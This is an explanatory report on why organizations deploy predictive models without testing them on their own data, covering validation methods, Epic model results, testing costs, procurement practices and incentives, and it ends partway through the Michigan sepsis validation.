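# Why organizations deploy AI models they have not tested on their own data, and what gets them to test

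## What local evaluation is and why a vendor's results may not carry over

Hospitals, banks and employers now make many decisions with the help of predictive models that someone else built. For example, a hospital might buy electronic health record (EHR) software to store its patient records. The software includes a score for the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon need intensive care or die. Once the hospital switches the score on, nurses see it beside each patient's name. The vendor has tested the score at a few other hospitals, but nobody knows how often it is right about this hospital's patients until somebody measures it.

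The hospital is the *deployer*, the organization that puts a model to use. The company that built or sells the model is the *vendor*. *Local evaluation* means measuring the model's accuracy or bias on the deployer's own data, for the deployer's own use, before or after launch. *External validation* is a broader term for any test on data from a place or period that the developers did not use to build the model. An external validation at a Michigan hospital is a local evaluation only for that hospital. *Monitoring* means repeating the measurement after launch.

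The same terms apply to a bank that buys a credit model or an employer that buys software to rank applicants, though both find it harder to tell whether the model was right. A loan can take years to go bad, and the employer never sees how applicants the software screened out would have performed.

### The steps of a local test

The hospital first has to decide what staff will do with the score. If a high score will bring a rapid response team to the bedside, the outcome to check against is something like transfer to intensive care or death within the next day. Convenient records can be poor measures of what the hospital cares about. For example, some models use past health care use to measure how ill people are, and so underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026, *Moving beyond the benchmarks*).

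Next the hospital runs the model silently. The software scores real patients, but staff do not see the scores, so care does not change. Old records are enough for a first look, but a run on current patients tests more. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) include choosing thresholds, testing the fit with daily work and checking fairness locally among the uses of a silent run.

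A silent run can also expose faults that no one would have thought to look for. At a children's hospital in Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model their team had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. They measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset but 0.50 on new patients, and the model flagged every new patient's kidney. The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files.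 Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining, it reached 0.91 in a second silent run.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) repeats a common rule of thumb that a local evaluation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. Reaching 100 cases means following about 1,400 patients if 7% have the outcome, or 5,000 if 2% do. A single hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition, and Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar institutions pool their data or that the hospital limit the model to common, well-tested uses.

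The hospital can then compare the model's scores with patients' outcomes, first for everyone and then by subgroup. Published studies often skip the subgroup comparison. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found explicit equity or subgroup analyses in only 20 of 275 records. Small numbers also make subgroup results hard to interpret. In the second silent run, the Toronto model caught all six obstructed kidneys among girls, but six cases are too few to be reassuring.

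### Reading the results

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital also needs *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should deteriorate. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) used data from 894 women to check a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. They also point out that dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe without changing the AUROC.

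To act on the scores, the hospital needs a threshold above which the model raises an alert. Three more measures depend on where it puts that line:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves alone.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right.

A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment about which mistake is worse. For the ovarian model, a commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. This is also why Van Calster and colleagues reject the idea that reaching a particular AUROC, such as 0.8, makes a model useful.

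Positive predictive value is the measure that the staff will feel, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. With *p* as the share of patients who have it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity at two hospitals, but 7% of patients have the condition at one and 2% at the other.

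| Per 10,000 patients | 7% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 700 | 200 |
| True alerts | 420 | 120 |
| False alerts | 1,395 | 1,470 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 23% | about 7.5% |

Staff at the second hospital answer nearly as many alerts as staff at the first (1,590 against 1,815) but find less than a third as many patients. The first hospital gets a little over three false alerts for each true one, and the second gets about twelve. If both hospitals will accept up to nine, the model is worth using at the first but worse than having no model at the second. Sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, so a vendor could report them correctly without warning the second hospital of the problem.

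The hospital can now decide whether to launch the model, leave it off, move the threshold, or recalibrate the model, which means adjusting the predicted risks to match local rates. Recalibration will not fix a model that ranks patients badly, because it leaves their order unchanged.

If the hospital launches the model, it continues to monitor performance, but the results are harder to interpret. When an alert leads to treatment that works, the predicted event never happens, so the alert looks like a false alarm. That is a good reason to measure performance before launch, when the model has not yet changed anyone's care.

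### Why results differ from place to place

The best evidence on vendor-supplied models concerns Epic Systems, an electronic health record company with about 41% of the inpatient market in 2025. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and then offers them to its customers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026) pooled 22 external validation studies and compared the results with Epic's own. For the model that predicts death within a year or less, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.89, while the outside studies averaged 0.76. For missed appointments the figures were 0.77 and 0.62, and for unplanned readmission 0.73 and 0.70. Epic's sepsis model, the best-known case, also performed worse in the outside studies than Epic had reported.

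Epic reported an AUROC of 0.80 for its deterioration score, and outside studies averaged 0.79. But across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. So a vendor's figure can be accurate as an average and still be too high or too low for a particular buyer.

Some of the gap comes from *different populations*. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model looked only at cancer patients and found 0.71 and 0.73; the third looked at adults aged 65 and over and found 0.82. Patients who resemble each other are harder to rank. In a test of 104 heart disease models cited by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data, and about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike. It would be unfair to blame the model's builders for that part, but the hospital still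 gets less accurate rankings.

*Definitions of the outcome* vary as well. The 27 studies in one review of delirium models identified delirium in about ten different ways, from formal rating scales to ward nurses' observations, and their rates of delirium varied widely. *Data entry* can make a model's inputs inconsistent too. In records from 19 hospitals, the share of ovarian tumor patients on hormonal therapy ranged from roughly zero to 20%, depending partly on which clinician had asked, because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

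A model's predictions can also depend on a hospital's *workflows*. One deep learning model seemed to detect hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and whose scans were matched on factors such as scanner model and the urgency of the order, the AUROC dropped to 0.52. The model had apparently learned a good deal about how the hospital handles patients whom doctors already suspect of having a fracture. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns more generally that clues from care already under way may be missing when staff most need the prediction.

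Even at the same threshold, a model can perform differently in different groups of patients. At a threshold of 45, Epic's end-of-life model flagged 63% of those who died among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, but only 23% among older adults in a health system in the southeastern United States.

A model's accuracy can also *change over time*. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland at the start of a ten-year period, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and actual mortality was 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have missed the widening gap between predicted and actual mortality.

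Some parts of a model do carry over. *Validation of prediction models*, a study of patients hospitalized with heart failure, found that the effect of each predictor hardly varied between centers or periods, while the underlying death rate varied a lot. This fits the wider pattern, in which calibration suffers more than ranking. A buyer with time for only one check beyond the AUROC should probably choose calibration.

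### When the model writes text

When a generative model drafts discharge letters, the hospital has no recorded outcome to compare them with, so someone has to judge the letters. Automated scores that count overlapping words are a weak substitute, since they can miss that a letter has left out a diagnosis. The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* calls for at least two independent experts for each review.

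In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's drafting tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a Dutch academic hospital. Two clinicians rated the generated summary and the physician's version for 292 of the hospital's own cases, without knowing which was which. The total scores did not differ, though the generated summaries were more concise and less complete. A hospital that looked only at average quality would have missed a difference in whether the clinicians would trust the summaries in routine care. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the generated ones, and both rejected nine generated summaries.

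The reviewers saw unedited drafts, but in daily use doctors must review and correct them. The study therefore measures what the tool produces and does not show how many errors a busy doctor would miss. The hospital also could not choose the model, which Epic selected and maintained.

That last point matters because a generative model can change under its users. In Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health*, a newer version of the same model family corrected errors that the older one had made systematically, and the next change could as easily go the other way. Their proposed minimum for a local test is modest:

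- at least 100 local notes, which two clinicians label independently;
- pass marks that the team sets before it sees any results;
- results by subgroup and a record of the failures;
- a new test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of note changes.

Saha and Edgcomb tested their workflow only on synthetic notes, so the list is sensible but not yet proven. A deployer can follow the last item only if the vendor tells it when something has changed.

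### What buyers mistake for a local test

A vendor's report is the most common substitute for local evaluation. It can help a buyer decide which products to examine further, but it describes patients at other organizations, and sometimes at very few of them. For example, Epic's readmission figure came from one site and its deterioration figures from three.

An audit on pooled data combines results from several deployers of one tool in a single analysis. It seems closer to a local evaluation, and New York City's law on hiring tools sometimes accepts such audits. Pooling helps when each deployer has too few cases alone, but it hides the differences between deployers that a local test is meant to find. The deterioration score had an AUROC of 0.80 across the seven Yale New Haven hospitals combined, and the hospital where it was 0.72 could not have learned of its problem from that figure.

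Piloting a tool to find out whether staff like it is different from testing its accuracy. In Toronto, Kwong and colleagues surveyed families, held meetings with clinicians and timed the software (a prediction took under a minute), and they kept all of this separate from accuracy. They were right to do so, because nurses can say whether alerts come too often or at a bad moment, but they can't tell from the alerts alone which patients the tool missed.

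## Why a buyer may skip the test: cost, divided responsibility and trust in others

A local test costs the buyer money now. Its benefits are uncertain, and many of them go to patients or applicants, so even a careful organization may decide not to bother. A buyer that considers only its own interests should test if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where

- *p* is the chance, as the buyer sees it, that the test would change its decision;
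- *s* is the share of the harm that the buyer itself bears;
- *H* is the harm, in dollars, that changing the decision would avoid;
- *C* is the cost of the test.

To judge whether the test is worth doing for everyone, leave out *s* and compare *p* × *H* with *C*.

### A hypothetical hospital

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital is about to switch on a deterioration score. It thinks there is a one in five chance (*p* = 0.2) that a test would lead it to leave the score off or change the threshold. Using a bad score would cause $500,000 of harm. The hospital would bear a fifth of that (*s* = 0.2), mostly through wasted staff time and occasional legal claims, and patients would bear the rest. The test costs $50,000.

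The hospital can expect to gain 0.2 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $20,000 from a test that costs $50,000, so it skips the test. Society as a whole would gain 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000, so the test is worth doing even though the hospital would expect to lose money on it.

| What changes | Hospital's expected gain | Hospital's cost | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Liability rules make it bear 60% of the harm | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
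| A vendor's tool or a shared service cuts the cost | $20,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Skipping the test brings an expected penalty of $35,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| It trusts the vendor and puts *p* at 0.05 | $5,000 | $50,000 | No |
| It cannot turn off or adjust the score, so *p* is 0 | $0 | $50,000 | No |

A $100,000 fine with a one in ten chance of enforcement has an expected cost of only $10,000, which is too little here to make the hospital test. A penalty for not testing also gives the hospital a reason to buy the cheapest test that satisfies the rule. Liability for harm at least gives it a reason to care whether the test would find a fault.

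If the hospital trusts the vendor enough to put *p* at 0.05, it will skip the test even if it has to pay for all of the harm, because 0.05 × $500,000 is only $25,000. If that trust is misplaced and the true chance is still one in five, the test is still worth $100,000 to society.

A test is valuable only if it can change a decision, so *p* is the chance of a bad result multiplied by the chance that the hospital would act on one, say 0.4 × 0.5. If the score is built into software that the hospital can't do without, and nobody there can switch the score off, the chance of acting is zero and so is the value of the test.

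Few purchasing committees do this calculation, and the rule leaves out some benefits, such as what staff learn from running a test. But the rule helps sort the reasons for not testing by which part of the calculation each one changes.

### What a local test costs

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually detailed record of testing two models at Stanford's hospitals. Both models, Epic's End of Life Index and one that Stanford had built, predict death within about a year. Clinicians wanted to use them to decide which patients to approach about their wishes for end-of-life care. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care) and compared the answers with the models' predictions.

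Auditing the two models took an estimated 145 staff hours in primary care, 111 in hospital medicine and 88 in inpatient oncology, for a total of 344 hours and an average of 115 per setting. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* gives the average as the time for the whole audit, which understates the total by about two thirds.

The clinicians' answers took only about seven of the 115 hours, while processing and analyzing the data took 48. In the two settings where the team had to ask colleagues for help, it spent about 24 hours on the requests and another 24 on a scheme to reward them with chocolate. The test took eight to ten months from start to finish. Lu and colleagues thought they could repeat it in about 75 hours of work per setting because they had already written the code.

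At $100 an hour, 115 hours would cost $11,500, and the hypothetical hospital would go ahead. But Stanford already had patient records in a standard research format, a daily feed of who was in the hospital, and people who knew how to use both. A hospital that first had to hire people with those skills would pay much more. Even Stanford needed an employee with special access to extract Epic's predictions, and could get them only from a single day in each setting.

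The results could plausibly have changed decisions. In hospital medicine, Epic's model flagged 20% of the patients whom the clinicians considered at risk, and Stanford's flagged 69%. The comparison may favor Stanford's model, because clinicians could see its flags, but not Epic's scores, when they answered. All ten clinicians and program leads who filled in a survey afterward said that a model's overall performance would affect whether they used it. The group was small and reported only its intentions, but its answers suggest that *p* is not always negligible.

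Radiology departments have to pay for expert readings, and the cost depends on how many cases they choose. A radiologist quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a study of a Swedish hospital, described reviewing between a hundred and a thousand cases before launch. At the hospital in *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals*, two expert radiologists reviewed each of 10,000 past cases, with a third to settle disagreements, before a three-month pilot began. If each reading took three minutes, the first two readings of every case would have taken 1,000 hours in total.

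The most detailed figures on the cost of testing a tool that writes text come from a vendor, Canvas Medical, which tested its own product, Hyperscribe. Hyperscribe turns recordings of medical visits into entries in the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing scoring guides for 823 cases. At $100 an hour, their time would cost about $92,000. Computing cost $25,334, nearly all of it for generating and scoring about 57,000 notes from seven versions of the product.

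A buyer with only one version to check could use far fewer cases, and might also let a language model write the scoring guides. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), put the cost of each guide at about two cents if a model wrote it and $29.50 if a clinician did. In the earlier rounds, two clinicians' guides ranked the notes more consistently with each other than with the model's guides. In the later rounds, the model's guides matched a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' guides matched each other, partly because the notes had become so good that little was left to rank. But a hospital with no clinician-written guides for comparison cannot tell how far to trust the model's.

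Public data on the total cost of a project are limited, so *FLARE* (2026) offers only an illustrative estimate of $23,000 to $36,500 for the staff time to build and validate a stroke-detection model in-house.

### The test that cost $2.50

A Nigerian study suggests that the fees for testing a model need not deter a buyer. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) tested six inexpensive language models that a financial technology company might use to spot fraud. They asked each model to classify 150 messages as safe, suspicious or a scam, including 66 written in the style of genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment companies. They also gave each model 160 prompts that tried to get it to write fraudulent messages. They ran both tests three times: with no instructions, with general safety instructions, and with instructions that named Nigerian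 institutions and explained how to tell real messages from fakes. The fees for all six models came to less than $2.50 in total.

The test was worth the money because it revealed differences between models that a buyer could not have guessed from general safety benchmarks, which contain no Nigerian bank alerts. With no instructions, Mistral Small wrongly flagged 85% of the genuine messages and GPT-4o mini 82%. With the Nigerian instructions, both still flagged 48.5%, far too many for a bank that doesn't want to alarm its customers. With the same instructions, Grok 3 Mini flagged 9% of genuine messages and missed 3% of scams, while Llama 3.3 flagged 6% and missed about 26%. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer would have to test those too.

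The $2.50 leaves out nearly all of the work. The researchers wrote the messages and prompts. An expert in Nigerian financial fraud then reviewed every label, and the team made 24 corrections. One person read and scored 2,880 responses to the fraud prompts, which would take 48 hours at a minute each. The study is also not a local evaluation as defined here, because the researchers wrote the messages themselves rather than taking them from a company's customers.

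Uduimoh and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the lack of a regulatory requirement, since the money and technology are within reach. The API bill alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, but their decision to publish the labeled messages supports it better. A second company can reuse the messages and have software check the answers against the labels automatically, so its test is nearly free even though the first was expensive. A company that wants to know about its own customers' messages still has to collect and label some.

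### Who pays for the test, and who is hurt

A test needs about as many cases at a small hospital as at a large one. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 patients in primary care and 66 in hospital medicine. A $50,000 test would cost $1 per admission at a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year and $25 at one with 2,000. A bad model can do less harm at a small hospital because it has fewer patients, but the test costs about the same, so a small buyer has less reason to test even if it is just as conscientious.

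The fixed cost of a test also has to come out of a thin budget. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, put total US spending on health information technology at about $46 billion, which has to cover business software, security, equipment and staff salaries. They point out that a license for a note-writing tool brings a hospital no new revenue. Testing the tool adds a second expense that brings in no revenue.

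Who suffers from an error depends on the kind of error. A false alarm wastes hospital staff's time, so somebody there will complain, but a missed case mainly hurts the patient. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, a model prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with cancer patients. According to Scientific American, a routine check showed that the model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. Those patients had no way to know that a prompt was missing. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool likewise has no way to know whether the tool made an error, and the employer loses little if the next applicant is nearly as good.

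Sometimes the buyer profits from errors. Jain and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation of an insurance algorithm that could be adjusted to produce more denials, with a promised saving of $3 for every $1 spent. A wrongly denied claim saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals. In the formula, *s* is then negative, so the insurer would prefer not to find the fault even if the test were free.

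When several organizations use the same model, each has a reason to wait and free-ride on the others' tests. If one hospital tests a widely used score and publishes the result, the others learn from it without doing the work. But accuracy varies from place to place, so another hospital's test is only a partial substitute for a local one. Waiting also helps only if test results are published. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* warns that journals and conferences may share evaluations too slowly and favor positive findings, so a hospital that waits may see mostly favorable results.

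Outside rich countries, buyers have even fewer published tests by others to rely on. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) of the auditing organization Eticas counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Eticas itself audited a Latin American model that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risk, and found that it mainly detected poverty and often scored children unlike any in its training data. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody ever released it, so another government considering a similar model could not have learned from it.

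Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors are scarce because funding is lacking, and that they will appear wherever someone requires audits and pays for them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits a buyer that could test and has no reason to.

Organizations get many models without buying them separately. A deterioration score, for example, comes as one feature of an EHR system that the hospital chose years earlier for other reasons. *Paying for clinical AI* describes an academic health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to DAX, a tool that drafts visit notes, at no apparent extra cost per user. The health system still needed ten people to install it, train users and deal with problems. When a model has no separate price, nobody has to justify buying it, and the cost of a test looks large by comparison.

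Contracts and access rules can also hinder testing. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging* (2024) lists patient privacy, intellectual property and the differing technical requirements of each model among the obstacles. To measure accuracy, a buyer needs stored predictions that it can match with outcomes, but not the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. If the contract allows access only after signing, the buyer must commit to paying before it can test.

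Finally, a bad result can be a liability. A hospital that tests a model, finds that it works poorly for one group and keeps using it has created evidence that it knew about the problem. If the hypothetical hospital thinks that holding such a result would add an expected $20,000 to its legal costs, that would cancel everything it hoped to gain from the test. This fear should matter most to buyers that cannot drop the model, because a buyer that acts on a bad result has a good defense in court. It is unclear how often the fear stops buyers from testing. The nearest evidence is about sellers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that legal risk was one reason vendors were reluctant to give details in public fact sheets. Buyers may think the same way, but that is an inference.

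### How seven US cities buy AI

So far this report has treated the buyer as one person weighing costs and benefits. In a real organization, one person finds the product, another signs the contract, a third uses the tool, and testing may not be assigned to anyone.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Most worked in technology or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

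In a formal purchase, the city invites proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract, which gives several people a chance to ask how well the product works. Much of the AI that the employees described never went through this process. City rules let staff acquire anything below a certain price at their own discretion, including free tools, cheap subscriptions and donated software. Some departments joined a contract that another government had negotiated. A procurement director explained that the price limits were meant to sort purchases by risk. Price is a worse guide to risk for AI than for office furniture, because even a free chatbot can give wrong answers to thousands of residents.

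Some cities required a technology review of all new software, while others let departments skip it. The reviews usually covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers tend to assume ordinary software does what its makers programmed it to do, so they did not typically ask whether a model's predictions were valid or its training data resembled the city's own. One employee said that inaccurate answers were "not part of the conversation" when the city bought a chatbot.

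Cities that did question vendors often got no useful answer. Three employees asked for accuracy by demographic group or similar breakdowns, and the vendors refused. Others got numbers they could not interpret. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for the R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model explains, but having nobody available who could say what value would be good enough.

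Power inside the city mattered as much as expertise. One city had made AI review a required approval, and an official there turned down a product when its vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. Six employees had struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had built into software the city already depended on. A test could have shown them that a feature was bad, but they might have kept it anyway, which is close to the case in the last row of the table.

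The employees also disagreed about whose job testing was. Four had evaluated models themselves. One worked in a department that wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective. The vendor supplied neither results nor advice, so the staff devised their own measures. Seven other employees thought the vendor should do the monitoring and auditing. Some interviewees recognized that a vendor has little reason to report unfavorable results.

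The study shows how testing gets missed, but it can't show how often. The researchers reached the cities through their own contacts, large cities are overrepresented, and 19 people are too few for meaningful percentages. Johnson and colleagues base their conclusion that most AI reaches cities through informal routes on city documents and what employees said, not on a count of purchases. City governments also follow public spending rules that don't apply to private employers, though cheap subscriptions and bundled features are just as common in companies.

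### Nobody to run the test, and no rule for stopping

Hospitals have some of the same problems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, lists staff turnover and lack of time, money and training as barriers to overseeing AI. It adds that the studies do not establish that these shortages cause the other gaps in oversight. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went further, saying he did not believe that any US health system was capable of validating an algorithm in clinical use. That may be close to the truth for continuous, thorough validation, but it is too strong a claim about testing in general, since Stanford had already run its audit.

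A team that is able to test a model may still lack permission to do so. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public education system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs. The team visited a school and had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months because each school required approvals and coordination. The other project analyzed recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling behind. Both models looked technically promising but stalled before wider use. The school system was developing these tools itself, whereas a buyer would face the vendor's conditions as well as the same approvals.

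A test also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for what result would stop the launch. The radiology department with 10,000 cases had such a rule and went ahead only after the AI and its radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time during the pilot. Many reviews have no such rule. Stanford's framework for reviewing AI covers whether a model is fair, useful and reliable, and ends with a decision to go ahead or not. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* points out that Stanford's framework sets no specific performance test for that decision. Without a rule, people have to discuss what to do about a disappointing result, and by then the contract, the training sessions and the launch date all make it harder to stop, so *p* is smaller than the people running the test may realize.

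### Taking someone else's word for it

A buyer may also skip the test because it thinks someone else, in medicine most often the regulator, has already done it. But FDA authorization covers only some tools and is limited evidence of their accuracy. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which almost half of the authorized AI tools had no clinical validation. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call testing on local data essential even after a regulator has cleared a product, and note that a department can do it before the tool enters daily work. Certificates for management systems are even weaker evidence of accuracy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organization's procedures and documents but not how any particular model behaves.

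Market share and the choices of similar organizations can also mislead when buyers copy one another. Suppose the first hospital adopts a score because the vendor's figures look good, the second partly because the first did, and the tenth because nine others have. The tenth thinks it is relying on nine separate judgments, but they may all rest on the vendor's one set of figures. Adoption by others is good evidence only if some of them tested the model. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's results for its end-of-life model with those of outside studies and found that even a popular vendor's figures can be too high for other hospitals.

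Buyers also sort tools by how dangerous they seem, which can be sensible. The health system behind *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* uses a short set of questions to decide which tools need a full review, and has classed about half as low-risk. This lets scarce reviewers spend their time where *H* is largest. But it is risky to judge a tool by the type of work it does. A claims tool can determine whether an elderly patient gets nursing care after leaving the hospital, even though claims processing sounds as harmless as scheduling or billing. In US health care, medical regulators don't review many of the products used for such work. According to *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools and Health Insurance Coverage Decisions*, insurance reviews are attractive to automate because the staff who do them find them tedious, and algorithms used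 for these reviews went wrong when people did not catch the errors.

Those insurance cases also show the weakness of relying on a human reviewer. A buyer may reason that a mistaken output does little harm because a professional will check it. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, most participants thought that physicians should take full responsibility for decisions they make with AI. Some physicians wanted to try a tool themselves before using it on patients. Trying it on a few familiar cases may build confidence, but it won't reveal an error rate of one in 20. Making physicians responsible can also lead a hospital to believe it has dealt with the risk when it has only shifted it to them.

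The evidence for these mental shortcuts comes from real organizations and from psychology experiments. In the city interviews and insurance investigations, people relied on vendors and reviewers who did not do what others expected of them. This doesn't show that trust caused the organizations to skip the test, because they often lacked money, staff or authority too. The many experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, are good evidence that a tired nurse or claims clerk will miss errors. They are weaker evidence that a purchasing committee skips tests for the same reason, because a committee has more time and more people, though it also has more opportunity to assume that someone else has checked.

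### Who should be testing, if each explanation is right

If cost and expertise are the main obstacles, large organizations will test more than small ones, and organizations with data scientists more than those without. Free tools should then raise testing most among small buyers. If the main problem is that outsiders bear the harm, a buyer's size should matter less than whether it loses money when the model is wrong. A bank should then test a model of loan defaults more carefully than an employer tests a tool that screens applicants, because the bank pays for its bad loans. The bank should check less carefully for good customers the model wrongly rejects, and hospitals should notice false alarms sooner than missed patients.

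If buyers free-ride on each other's tests, the first users of a product should test it much more than later ones, especially after someone publishes a reassuring result. If bundling discourages testing, a hospital should test the products it buys separately more often than the scores that came with its records system. If fear of holding a bad result matters, buyers will test less where a poor result could be used against them, or will test through their lawyers and publish nothing.

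If the organizational explanation is right, testing depends on whether someone has the job and the power to reject a tool. Two cities of the same size and wealth could then behave quite differently, as some cities in the interviews did. If misplaced trust is the reason, even rich, well-staffed organizations will leave a tool untested when it has a regulator's clearance, a famous vendor, an administrative label or a professional who signs off on each output. Testing will also jump after a well-publicized failure, even if the cost and the law stay the same.

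Several of these predictions overlap. Large hospitals have more money, more data scientists, more patients who could be harmed and more formal review, so almost every explanation would fit a finding that they test more. We can learn more from changes that affect only one part of the formula. If small hospitals get a free testing tool and still don't use it, cost was not the main obstacle. If a law requires tests and the buyers who comply never change or drop a tool, the penalty has changed *C* but not *p*.

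## A sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three people who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics save lives, but early sepsis is hard to tell apart from other illnesses, so in 2018 Epic released a model to warn staff that a patient was likely to develop it. The Epic Sepsis Model is a fairly simple formula (a logistic regression) that turns information in the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

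Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and included it in its EHR software, so hospitals already using Epic didn't have to shop for a sepsis model. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents. The first independent test, as far as its authors knew, came out in June 2021.

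### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had licensed the sepsis model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* recounts that he became curious about how little vendors disclosed. He and his colleagues published their validation of the model as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

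Researchers compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the alerted patients went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, but the study's counts give eight.) If staff had instead reevaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case.

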